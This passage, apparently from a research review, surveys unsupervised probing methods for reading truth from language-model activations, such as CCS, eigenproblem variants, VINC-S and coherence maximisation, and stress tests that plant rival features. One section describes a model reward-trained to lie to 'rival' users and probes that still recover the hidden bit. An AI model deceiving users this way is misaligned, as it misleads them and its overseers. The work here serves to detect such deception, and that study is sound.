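| Probe trained on labels | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

CCS beat prompting by four points on average but fell more than twelve points short of a labelled probe. The models tested date from 2019 to 2021, so CCS may not have the same advantage over prompting in current models, which follow instructions much better.

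Other tests suggested that CCS was not just recovering the model's output. A probe fitted to one dataset often worked on others, even when the answers were "positive" and "negative" instead of "yes" and "no". Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers, such as a human life expectancy of ten years, before each question. UnifiedQA's accuracy under prompting fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's rose from 82.1 to 83.8. They had hoped the model would imitate the errors while still representing the truth. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have confused the model instead.

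### What the contrast pairs contribute

The third row of the table comes from a much simpler method that uses no probabilities and no explicit rule about negation. It subtracts the normalised activations of each "No" text from those of its "Yes" text, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Its average accuracy was still 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for CCS. That is an improvement of 20.1 points over random guessing, compared with 21.2 for CCS.

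The contrast pairs therefore seem to contribute much more than the loss. The two texts in a pair share their topic, style and length, so subtraction removes most of what the model represents about them. Normalisation then removes the average effect of the last word. If truth is the main difference left, almost any method for finding the largest difference will recover it.

The principal component does use the negation relation implicitly, as the research group EleutherAI points out. Let $a$ be the reading on a "Yes" text and $b$ the reading on its "No" text. Both average zero after normalisation, so the method looks for the direction with the largest average of

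$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab.$$

The last term is positive when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other two terms grow with the size of the readings, whatever their signs. Principal component analysis therefore combines a consistency term with a non-collapse term, much as CCS does, and both methods depend on salience.

### Why confidence matters more than consistency

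Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined the two terms of the CCS loss separately. They used Llama-2-7b and trained each probe from 30 random starting points. With activations from the answer word, average accuracy ranged from 100 per cent on a dataset of comparisons to 54 per cent on RTE, where the model must judge whether one text follows from another.

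On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained only on the confidence term of its loss had an average accuracy of 81 to 100 per cent, depending on the dataset. Probes trained only on the consistency term, which contains the rule about negation, averaged 60 to 70 per cent.

Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence term to prevent collapse. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent it instead by fixing the length of $\theta$ and removing directions along which the training activations did not vary. Consistency alone still averaged only 58 to 77 per cent, so the confidence term must do more than prevent collapse.

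They argue that this happens because confident probabilities require large readings, which are easiest to get along directions where the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component, compared with about 0.01 expected for two random directions in a space of this size.

Large readings matter because consistency means little when the readings are small. The table gives the readings of three imaginary directions on one contrast pair:

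| Direction | Readings $a$, $b$ | $(a+b)^2$ | $(a-b)^2$ | $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly opposite | 1, −0.9 | 0.01 | 3.61 | −0.9 |
| Faint | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Loud but unrelated | 4, 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Minimizing $(a+b)^2$ selects the direction with small readings, even though its two readings have the same sign. Maximizing $(a-b)^2$, as in principal component analysis, selects the one with large readings. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) described CCS as a compromise between these sums and differences. Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum should instead be small relative to the readings, a criterion they call *relative contrast consistency*.

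One of their versions subtracts the squared readings from the squared sum. Since

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab,$$

the search looks for the direction of length 1 with the most negative total of $ab$ over all pairs. In the table, that is the roughly opposite direction. This is an *eigenproblem*, which standard software solves exactly. It has no random starting point, so it gives the same direction every time, apart from the sign. A version that divides the squared sum by the squared readings gave similar results.

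When CCS was reliable, the eigenproblem matched it. The difference from plain principal component analysis was clearest when Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself:

| Dataset | CCS, median | Top principal component | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Cities and their countries | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |
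| IMDB film reviews | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 47% | 49% | 48% |
| RTE | 57% | 58% | 58% |

In the first three rows, the pairs alone were not enough to identify truth, because something else varied more at the full stop and truth appeared in the second or fourth principal component. So the near tie between CCS and principal component analysis in 2022 depended partly on where the researchers read the activations. But no method did well on COPA or RTE.

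### What the eigenvalues reveal

Solving an eigenproblem gives a full set of perpendicular directions, each with an *eigenvalue* that measures how strongly its readings oppose each other across the pairs. If the pairs differ in only one respect, one eigenvalue should stand out. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews, but found more even eigenvalues for the datasets on which CCS was unreliable.

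Two eigenvalues stood out for COPA. Each COPA question describes an event and asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect. The two texts in a contrast pair give different sentences as the answer. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the first eigenvector gave 3.2 when the given answer was that the guests went hungry and −2.3 when it was that the guests were gracious. Other strongly contrasting examples fit this pattern, so the direction seemed to represent how unpleasant the given answer was.

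Sentiment can be mistaken for truth here, much as the side of the ball can be mistaken for the intended concept in Pong. When one sentence is pleasant and the other unpleasant, switching the answer reverses sentiment as reliably as it reverses truth. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes, so truth was apparently present but less prominent. Farquhar and colleagues, who proved that consistency can't single out truth, likewise concluded that CCS seems to find the most prominent feature.

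A researcher can use the eigenvalues, without labels, to detect that a dataset contains more than one contrast. Working out what each direction means still requires labels or a close look at examples. Even when only one eigenvalue is large, the feature it corresponds to may not be the intended one.

Using several kinds of pair can help. Schouten and Bloem made four versions of each statement about a city by changing the country and adding "not". The search found three directions, which correspond to the last three columns here:

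| Statement | Statement is true | Claim without "not" is true | Contains "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | Yes |

Adding "not" reverses the statement's truth but leaves the third column unchanged. Changing the country reverses both truth and the third column but leaves the fourth unchanged. Only truth reverses under both changes, so requiring both reversals rules out the third and fourth columns. Sentiment could still meet this requirement if the true statements in a dataset were also the pleasant ones.

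### Adding paraphrases

Rewording a statement should also leave its truth unchanged. EleutherAI built this invariance into a method called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. For each statement, the researchers wrote several paraphrases of it and of its negation.

Let $u^+$ be the probe's average reading over the paraphrases of a statement, and $u^-$ its average over the paraphrases of the negation. Without the optional supervision, VINC-S looks for the direction of length 1 that maximises

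$$\alpha\big[\mathrm{Var}(u^+)+\mathrm{Var}(u^-)\big] \;-\; \beta\,S \;-\; 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(u^+,u^-).$$

The first term rewards readings that vary across statements. In the middle term, $S$ measures how much the readings vary among paraphrases, such as "Cats are mammals" and "A cat is a mammal." The last term rewards opposite readings for a statement and its negation. The supervised term, when used, rewards a gap between the average readings of true and false examples.

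Each term is quadratic in the probe's weights, so the best direction is again an eigenvector. The researchers can compute it directly, which avoids one problem with CCS: its results vary from run to run. They still used labelled examples to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

The researchers tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, a set of language models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They fitted probes to easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. They measured *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

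| Method | AUROC, averaged over all layers |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the labelled true and false averages | 0.63 |
| Principal component of the contrast pairs | 0.611 |

EleutherAI considered the project largely unsuccessful. The best settings used the variance term and left out negation consistency, because including negation consistency made the results worse when averaged across layers. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly, if at all. At the layers where researchers would normally place a probe, nearly all settings with the variance term performed about equally well.

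One limitation is that the probes used activations from the answer word, whereas the models' training had focused on the end of the question. The relations themselves may be a larger problem, because "what Bob would say" keeps its value under paraphrase and reverses under negation, just as truth does. If a model represents both, neither relation can distinguish them, however well the optimiser works. Paraphrases exclude features of the wording, but they don't exclude "what Bob would say" because it is a feature of the meaning.

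### Rankings, polarity and logic

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from yes-or-no questions to ordering lists, such as countries by size. When asked about two items at a time, a language model can give answers that form a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A probe that gives each item a single score cannot produce such a circle.

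One of their losses requires the scores of any two items to differ by at least a margin $m$, in either direction:

$$\min\big\{\max(0,\ s_A-s_B+m),\ \max(0,\ s_B-s_A+m)\big\}.$$

The loss is zero whenever the scores are far enough apart, whatever their order. Ten countries can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and the loss can be zero for all of them. The size ranking therefore has to come from the activations, which Stoehr and colleagues collected with sentences like "The size of Canada is…" to make size stand out. Their most successful loss compares three items at a time and requires one of them to be clearly closer to one of the other two.

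The ranking probes beat prompting on two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and did at least as well on the much larger MPT-7B. The loss doesn't determine which end of the ranking is the top, so the researchers counted a reversed ranking as correct. This inflates scores on short lists. If the better direction is chosen for each list separately, a random order of four items gets 69 per cent of the pairs right on average. The comparison with prompting is still fair, because the researchers scored both methods the same way.

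Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used negation to check a CCS probe after training. They paired harmful statements about social groups with safe ones, added "Yes" and "No" to each, and compared the four readings. Their *contradiction index* is

$$p(\text{safe, yes})\,p(\text{harmful, yes}) + p(\text{safe, no})\,p(\text{harmful, no}).$$

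If the probe gives 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No" on the safe statement, and 0.11 and 0.89 on the harmful one, the index is 0.17. If it gives 0.9 and 0.1 on both statements, the index is 0.82.

As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which changed the index by 0.322 on average across their larger models. Switching between two styles of harmful and safe pairs changed it by only 0.073. So the probes responded to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. But a probe for offensiveness would pass this control too, because a pair without a working "not" no longer contrasts an offensive statement with its denial.

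Other logical relations can constrain the labels further. For two unrelated claims, A and B, and the combined claim "A and B", there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to label the three claims true or false if negation is the only rule. Adding the rule that "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true leaves four, one for each combination of A and B. This rule can also determine the sign, that is, which of the two labels means true. For example, if A is true and B is false, the combined claim is false, and reversing all three labels would break the rule.

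All four remaining labellings are coherent, so logic can't determine which is correct. With $n$ independent claims there are $2^n$ coherent labellings, including the beliefs of a person who is consistently wrong. *CCS on compound sentences* describes an attempt to filter out unwanted features using logical relations between sentences. The method splits "This is a red apple" into "This is an apple" and "This is red", and applies CCS to sentences with two clauses.

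Entailment provides another test of a truth probe, which should give "Rex is an animal" a high reading when it follows the premise "Rex is a dog". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) compares probe readings for premises that entail, contradict or have no bearing on a hypothesis, and finds that truth directions are sensitive to context. Logic requires some sensitivity, but the readings should change only when the premise is relevant.

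### Searching for labels instead of a direction

*Internal coherence maximisation* searches for a consistent set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a language model many unlabelled examples and look for labels that maximise

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}.$$

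The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second enforces simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight, then adds or revises one at a time. The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as training data.

On maths solutions, this method reached 77.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.1 for training on correct labels and 67.0 for the best CCS probe. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9, 92.0 and 63.0. But the method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, a connection the model would not have learned in training.

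Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while enforcing logical consistency, recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. The second procedure did not directly optimise how well the labels predicted one another, which Wen and colleagues had considered the most important part of the method.

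The follow-up also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information about the correct labels. Its consistency rule required two answers to have the same label exactly when their correct labels matched, so a confident label for one answer could determine the rest. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on pairs of chatbot responses, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to 46. A probe also based on mutual prediction performed about as well as CCS.

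*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that, for such methods, maximising coherence is equivalent to preferring behaviour with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. This resembles Hänni's argument that a concept found with few constraints must be natural to the network. However, both the truth and a widespread human misconception may have short descriptions in a model's terms.

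## Stress tests with planted rival features

A CCS probe that identifies the sentiment of film reviews may have succeeded only because sentiment was the most noticeable contrast in the data. To test this, researchers add a rival feature to the prompts at random, independently of the correct answers, and score the probe against both the rival feature and the correct answers. A probe that tracks the rival feature predicts it almost perfectly but matches the correct answers only about half the time. A probe that has found neither feature scores about 50 per cent on both.

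### "Banana" and "Shed"

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues ran a series of such tests on three language models: Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters; T5-11B, one of the models Burns and colleagues had used; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. They compared CCS with principal component analysis and with k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters, and ran each method with 50 random seeds.

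In the first test, each contrast pair consisted of two copies of a film review, one followed by the label "positive" and the other by "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the rest. The unlabelled methods identified sentiment well in Chinchilla without these words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent when they were added. Principal component analysis and k-means detected the added word instead.

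The CCS probes split into two groups, and many of them predicted the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. All 50 probes used the same data and loss and differed only in their starting weights, so those weights determined which feature the search returned.

A probe trained on labels could still detect the sentiment, so the activations still contained it. The result also depended on the task. When Chinchilla chose a text's topic, the correct choice was more prominent than the added word. Principal component analysis and k-means remained accurate, while CCS sometimes returned the topic and sometimes the word. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models.

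This test is heavy-handed, because the researchers read the activations at the end of the text, where they had placed the rival feature. But it raises a puzzle about the constraint, because CCS looks for opposite readings from the two texts in a pair, even though both end with the same word.

### How a repeated word can satisfy negation

The probe can read a combination of the word and the label. In the table, a reading of 1 stands for "Banana", "positive" or a true text, and −1 stands for the alternative. Each cell gives the reading on the text labelled "positive", then on the text labelled "negative".

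| Review | Added word | Word | Label | Truth | Word × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Positive | Shed | −1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Negative | Banana | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Negative | Shed | −1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

The planted word alone violates the constraint. The label satisfies it, but normalisation removes the label. The product of the word and the label also satisfies the constraint, and normalisation leaves it in place because its average over all the "positive" texts is zero. If a probe reads this product, averaging its two readings in the usual way detects "Banana" perfectly. Truth has the same form, since it is the product of the review's sentiment and the label.

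A linear probe cannot compute this product from the word and the label, so the model must already represent it along a separate direction. In *Discussion* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a post accompanying the paper, Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, reported seeing such directions in plots of the activations. Marks doubted this and ran experiments to disprove it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024).

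Marks used true and false statements about cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on Llama-2-13B could detect almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. They could still do so after Marks applied the same operation as CCS normalisation, centring the activations for statements with and without "not" separately so that the probes could no longer detect "not" itself. A commenter who tried something similar on another model reached only 75 per cent accuracy, so the effect may vary.

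Nobody has settled why a model would represent such a useless combination. One suggestion is that the model represents each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a probe can detect the difference. Whatever the reason, many features that stay the same across a contrast pair can produce combinations that change sign and could be mistaken for the target concept.

### Alice's opinion

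Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic rival feature, a person's opinion. They introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. In Chinchilla, the unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups.

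With Chinchilla and T5-11B, the methods reliably followed Alice's opinion after one mention. With T5-FLAN-XXL, they did so only after several mentions, such as "She is sure you also think it is positive". Repeating an opinion makes it more prominent without changing its content, so this is good evidence that prominence matters, but weaker evidence that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The researchers note that a probe would give the same answers if it only detected whether the opinion and the label used the same word.

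In a third test, Alice's opinion was only implied. The prompt showed Alice choosing the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. The model then saw a new text without Alice's answer. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. Again, the probes differed only in their starting weights. Principal component analysis and k-means kept giving the correct topic, so CCS, which has an explicit consistency term, was easier to mislead here.

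This last result seems fragile. It did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three smaller models. They suspect that smaller models represent Alice's unstated opinion less clearly.

### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues also proposed a remedy that averages the two activation vectors in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalises each group separately. If "Banana" pairs form one group, word × label equals 1 on every "positive" text in it, so subtracting the group's average removes this product. The truth feature remains if the group contains both positive and negative reviews.

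The table gives their results for Mistral-7B.

| Rival | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method closed more than half of the gap to a labelled probe in three of the four rows. In the third row, only a few of the original CCS probes had followed Alice. Most had dropped to around chance, so a rival feature can make a search fail even when the search doesn't find that feature instead.

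Cluster normalisation could remove truth along with the rival feature. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average may contain its sentiment. If the algorithm grouped positive reviews together, every "positive" text in that group would be true, and normalising the group would remove what those texts share. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about the answer. This assumption seems to have held well enough in most of their tests, although cluster normalisation worsened the explicit-opinion results on one model, Phi-2.

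Cluster normalisation did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had found that unlabelled probes on Chinchilla did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt asked the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Attributing these instructions to a professor made little difference. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B with a different set of claims. The principal component's accuracy rose from 66 to 79 per cent with the literal instructions, with or without cluster normalisation. A labelled probe reached 81 per cent with either prompt, so the instructions mainly changed how easily an unlabelled search found the answers. A researcher without labels could not tell which prompt gave the more accurate probe.

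### Professors, punctuation and politics

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including CCS, principal component analysis, prompting methods and probes trained on easier labelled problems. In the main dataset, each school maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge whether the first was better.

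The stress tests used three rival features, one at a time. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In another, one randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation. In the third, one randomly chosen solution was in the past or future tense.

| Rival | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
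| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Changed tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer did the most harm because it was the most salient. Salience would matter because principal component analysis picks the direction with the largest variance. Suppose truth gives readings of 3 and −3 on each pair, in one order or the other, and the rival gives 2 and −2 along a perpendicular direction. The differences within each pair are then 6 in size for truth and 4 for the rival, so the variances are 36 and 16, and the analysis returns truth. If the rival's readings grow to 4 and −4, its variance rises to 64, the analysis returns the rival, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. A weaker rival can therefore satisfy the constraint perfectly and still barely affect accuracy. CCS also tends to select directions with large readings.

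However, the researchers inferred how salient each rival was from the damage it did. A better test would measure each rival's variance first and use it to predict the damage. Unlike the other rivals, the professor is also a plausible source of evidence. If the model's estimate of which solution is right is uncertain, the professor's answer might reasonably change it. Part of the drop could then reflect a change in what the model represents as true, not just the method's failure to find it.

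Two further tests used rival features that were already in the data. The LIAR dataset contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. When it asked about correctness, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles of principal components. This may be partly because an 8-billion-parameter model lacks many of the outside facts needed to judge correctness, while leaning is often evident from the wording.

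The other dataset consisted of comments on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better, for every method except bootstrapped prompting, which feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples. As in Pong, the search tended to return the more prominent contrast instead of the one the prompt asked for.

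### Combining probes and adding easy labels

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, a less salient one may be right. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined many probes, using the first 128 or 256 principal components or the same number of random directions. They added the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the current ensemble on at least half of the examples.

The ensemble of principal components avoided political leaning in LIAR but not toxicity in the news comments. Agreement among probes helps only if the rival feature does not dominate the ensemble. Giving every probe's scores the same variance, a plausible way to prevent this, made performance worse on the maths problems with a professor.

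A second remedy adds labels from an easier task, comparing two numbers. In one version, the researchers used these labels to weight the probes in an ensemble. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons got about 55 times the weight of one that performed at chance. In another version, they trained a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss for the difficult examples and a supervised loss for the easy ones.

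The second version has a clear weakness. Suppose the probe's reading is

$$a\,t(x) + b\,r(x),$$

where $t$ is truth and $r$ is the rival. Number comparisons contain no professors or political opinions, so $r$ hardly varies there. The easy labels then determine $a$ but say almost nothing about $b$, which the unlabelled loss can still make large. Easy labels can settle which end of the direction means "true", but they exclude a rival only if it varies in the easy data and disagrees with the labels there. In the experiments, this combined probe still followed political leaning in LIAR and toxicity in the news comments. Canavan and colleagues found that their remedies sometimes beat existing methods, but that none did so reliably.

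They also tried cluster normalisation on the maths problems with a professor, but it didn't noticeably improve the results. One possible reason is that the rival feature here, a match between the professor's number and one of two solutions, doesn't sort the pairs into visible groups as "Banana" and "Shed" do.

### When the data break other assumptions

CCS normalisation assumes balanced data, so it should remove truth altogether when every claim in the training data is false. But Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and principal component analysis worked at least as well on maths data containing only incorrect solutions as on balanced data. Both methods did much worse on data containing only correct solutions, as expected.

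Results were poorer for detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model. Performance was low even on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the same experiments, attributes this to salient features such as answer length.

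The confidence term also assumes that every question has an answer. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions, the unlabelled methods gave about equally confident outputs for both. CCS learned to separate the maths from the politics.

### Weak constraint or weak data

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unlabelled methods return whichever feature is most prominent. The planted words, the repeated opinions and the 2026 results all fit this. They also report that CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. For example, two methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree on 68 per cent of questions if their errors were independent.

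The agreement suggests that negation limits the search to contrasts, and that prominence then largely determines which contrast the search returns. It does not show that negation is irrelevant, because principal component analysis also uses negation implicitly, and Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem sometimes recovered truth where the top principal component did not.

Other results suggest that better data could help. Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy without labels, at least for random words. Marks criticises the film-review prompts because a probe could do well on them by combining simple cues, such as whether "great" appears in the review and "positive" in the label. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) drops the consistency assumption and contrasts a question's correct option with its distractors.

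A further constraint could exclude the planted rivals. Replacing "Banana" with "Shed" while keeping the review and label fixed should leave truth unchanged but reverse the rival feature, word × label. The same applies to reversing Alice's opinion. None of these experiments imposed such a constraint, and doing so requires knowing the rival in advance. The constraint would be harder to apply to political leaning, since rewriting a statement to change its leaning may also change whether it is true.

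The stress tests provide little evidence about constraints richer than negation, which Canavan and colleagues leave for future work. Bootstrapped prompting uses no contrast pairs but still followed political leaning in LIAR, so the problem is not specific to negation. The closest test of a richer constraint is EleutherAI's work on models trained to make Bob's errors, where adding paraphrases helped slightly, if at all.

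Farquhar and colleagues expect richer constraints to exclude random words but not other people's beliefs. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and such beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth. In their post, they give a 70 per cent chance that consistency-based methods in general will not directly help with alignment, and a more than 95 per cent chance that CCS itself will not. They tried to show CCS returning a political group's mistaken beliefs, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. They still thought the hypothesis was probably right, though these experiments do not establish it.

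## Telling the target concept from its impostors

A researcher who suspects that a network represents both the truth and a political group's beliefs needs inputs on which the two differ, because fitting the same constraint more carefully can't tell them apart.

### When two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which two candidates coincide in one context and differ in another. A prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change at random between trials, so the bit can't be inferred from the letter alone.

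| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer have the same labels, so fitting a probe for either one on these trials alone gives the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Adding more ally trials won't help determine which quantity the probe measures.

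On rival trials, the label for the bit is always the opposite of the label for the prescribed answer, so the probe's AUROCs for the two sum to one. For example, suppose the probe scores two trials with bit 1 at 0.85 and 0.3, and two trials with bit 0 at 0.9 and 0.8. A trial with bit 1 outscores a trial with bit 0 in only one of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

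Jayabahu used rewards to train the language model Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 for the bit on rival trials. A probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations, averaged over three training runs. Alone, this second result could wrongly suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth.

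The second probe also had more data, 700 examples compared with about 350, and the study did not compare probes trained on equal amounts. The study therefore shows that the bit was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Perfect aliasing also does not always produce the wrong reading. In two other models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the bit.

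All the main experiments use this one game, and because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. In a variant, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. For this computed bit, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying in the variant, but reward training never made the model lie reliably there.

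These probes had a correct label for every trial, so the ambiguity also affects labelled search. It arises whenever the data don't distinguish between two candidates.

### Separating value from the ball in Pong

The search by Dumas and colleagues returned the ball's side and direction instead of the expected result. A test has to allow for the free sign of the probe. A state where the ball is on my side and I am about to lose doesn't rule out the ball feature, because the same feature with its sign reversed would agree with the expected result. The suggestion to move the paddle instead of the ball avoids this problem, and it works for either player:

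| State | Ball on my side | Ball approaching me | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball coming, my paddle can reach it | 1 | 1 | About 0 |
| Ball coming, my paddle cannot reach it | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| I have just hit the ball, opponent can reach it | 1 | −1 | About 0 |
| I have just hit the ball, opponent cannot reach it | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first two rows differ only in the position of my paddle. Any mixture of the two ball features has the same value in both rows, so this comparison can exclude every such mixture, but not a probe for the gap between paddle and ball. To rule out that probe, the researcher can add slow balls that a distant paddle still has time to reach.

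Some rivals are harder to anticipate. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the computer opponent in Atari Pong follows the ball so closely that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99 per cent correlated. Agents trained against this opponent seemed to watch the ball, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents' scores dropped to the level of random play. A probe for the ball's height, fitted on ordinary games, could be detecting the opponent's paddle instead. *JAXtari* (2026), a collection of easily modified Atari-style games, includes versions of Pong that weaken the correlation by making the opponent move randomly or stand still after returning the ball.

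Unfamiliar states can also change the quantity the researcher is looking for. The expected result depends on how the agent plays, so if an agent becomes helpless when its opponent disappears, its true chances of winning fall, whatever the network estimates. It is therefore safer to make small changes and to check the actual result by letting the agent play on from each constructed state.

Software can help find inputs that tell the candidates apart. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a classifier trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could use either the animal or the background. The paper's method trains several classifiers that all fit the labels but make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled photos. It requires independence rather than just disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every photo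 while using the same feature. A search without labels could instead require each candidate to satisfy the constraint, while keeping the predictions independent.

### How many labels the remaining freedom requires

Once the candidates disagree, labels can decide between them. The number required depends on what the constraint leaves open. These counts assume exact readings and exact labels:

| Left open by the constraint | Labels needed |
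|---|---|
| Sign | One |
| Scale and offset | Two, with different values |
| Weights in a mixture of $k$ quantities | $k$, on suitably varied inputs |
| Any increasing rescaling | No finite number for an exact answer |
| Which member of each contrast pair is positive | One per pair |

Suppose a probe reads 3 in a state whose value is −0.5 and 7 in a state whose value is 0.5. If only the scale and offset are unknown, the value is (reading − 5) / 4. Exact antisymmetry removes the offset, so one label determines the scale and sign.

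An arbitrary increasing rescaling is different because each label fixes only one point on the curve. Placing every value to within 0.05 takes 21 labels, spaced 0.1 apart between −1 and 1. Antisymmetry reduces this to ten. But the result of one chess game is a very noisy label for the expected result. Estimating an average result with a standard error of 0.05 can take 400 games, so calibrating ten points could take 4,000.

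An inaccurate probe also needs more than one label to determine its sign. If it is right on 80 per cent of questions, a single label will give the wrong sign one time in five. A majority vote over nine labels reduces this to about 2 per cent.

Identifying a mixture of directions soon requires many labels. The imagined chess network had 2,048 independent directions that change sign when the players swap sides. Finding the right combination could take 2,048 labels, at which point the researcher is doing ordinary regression.

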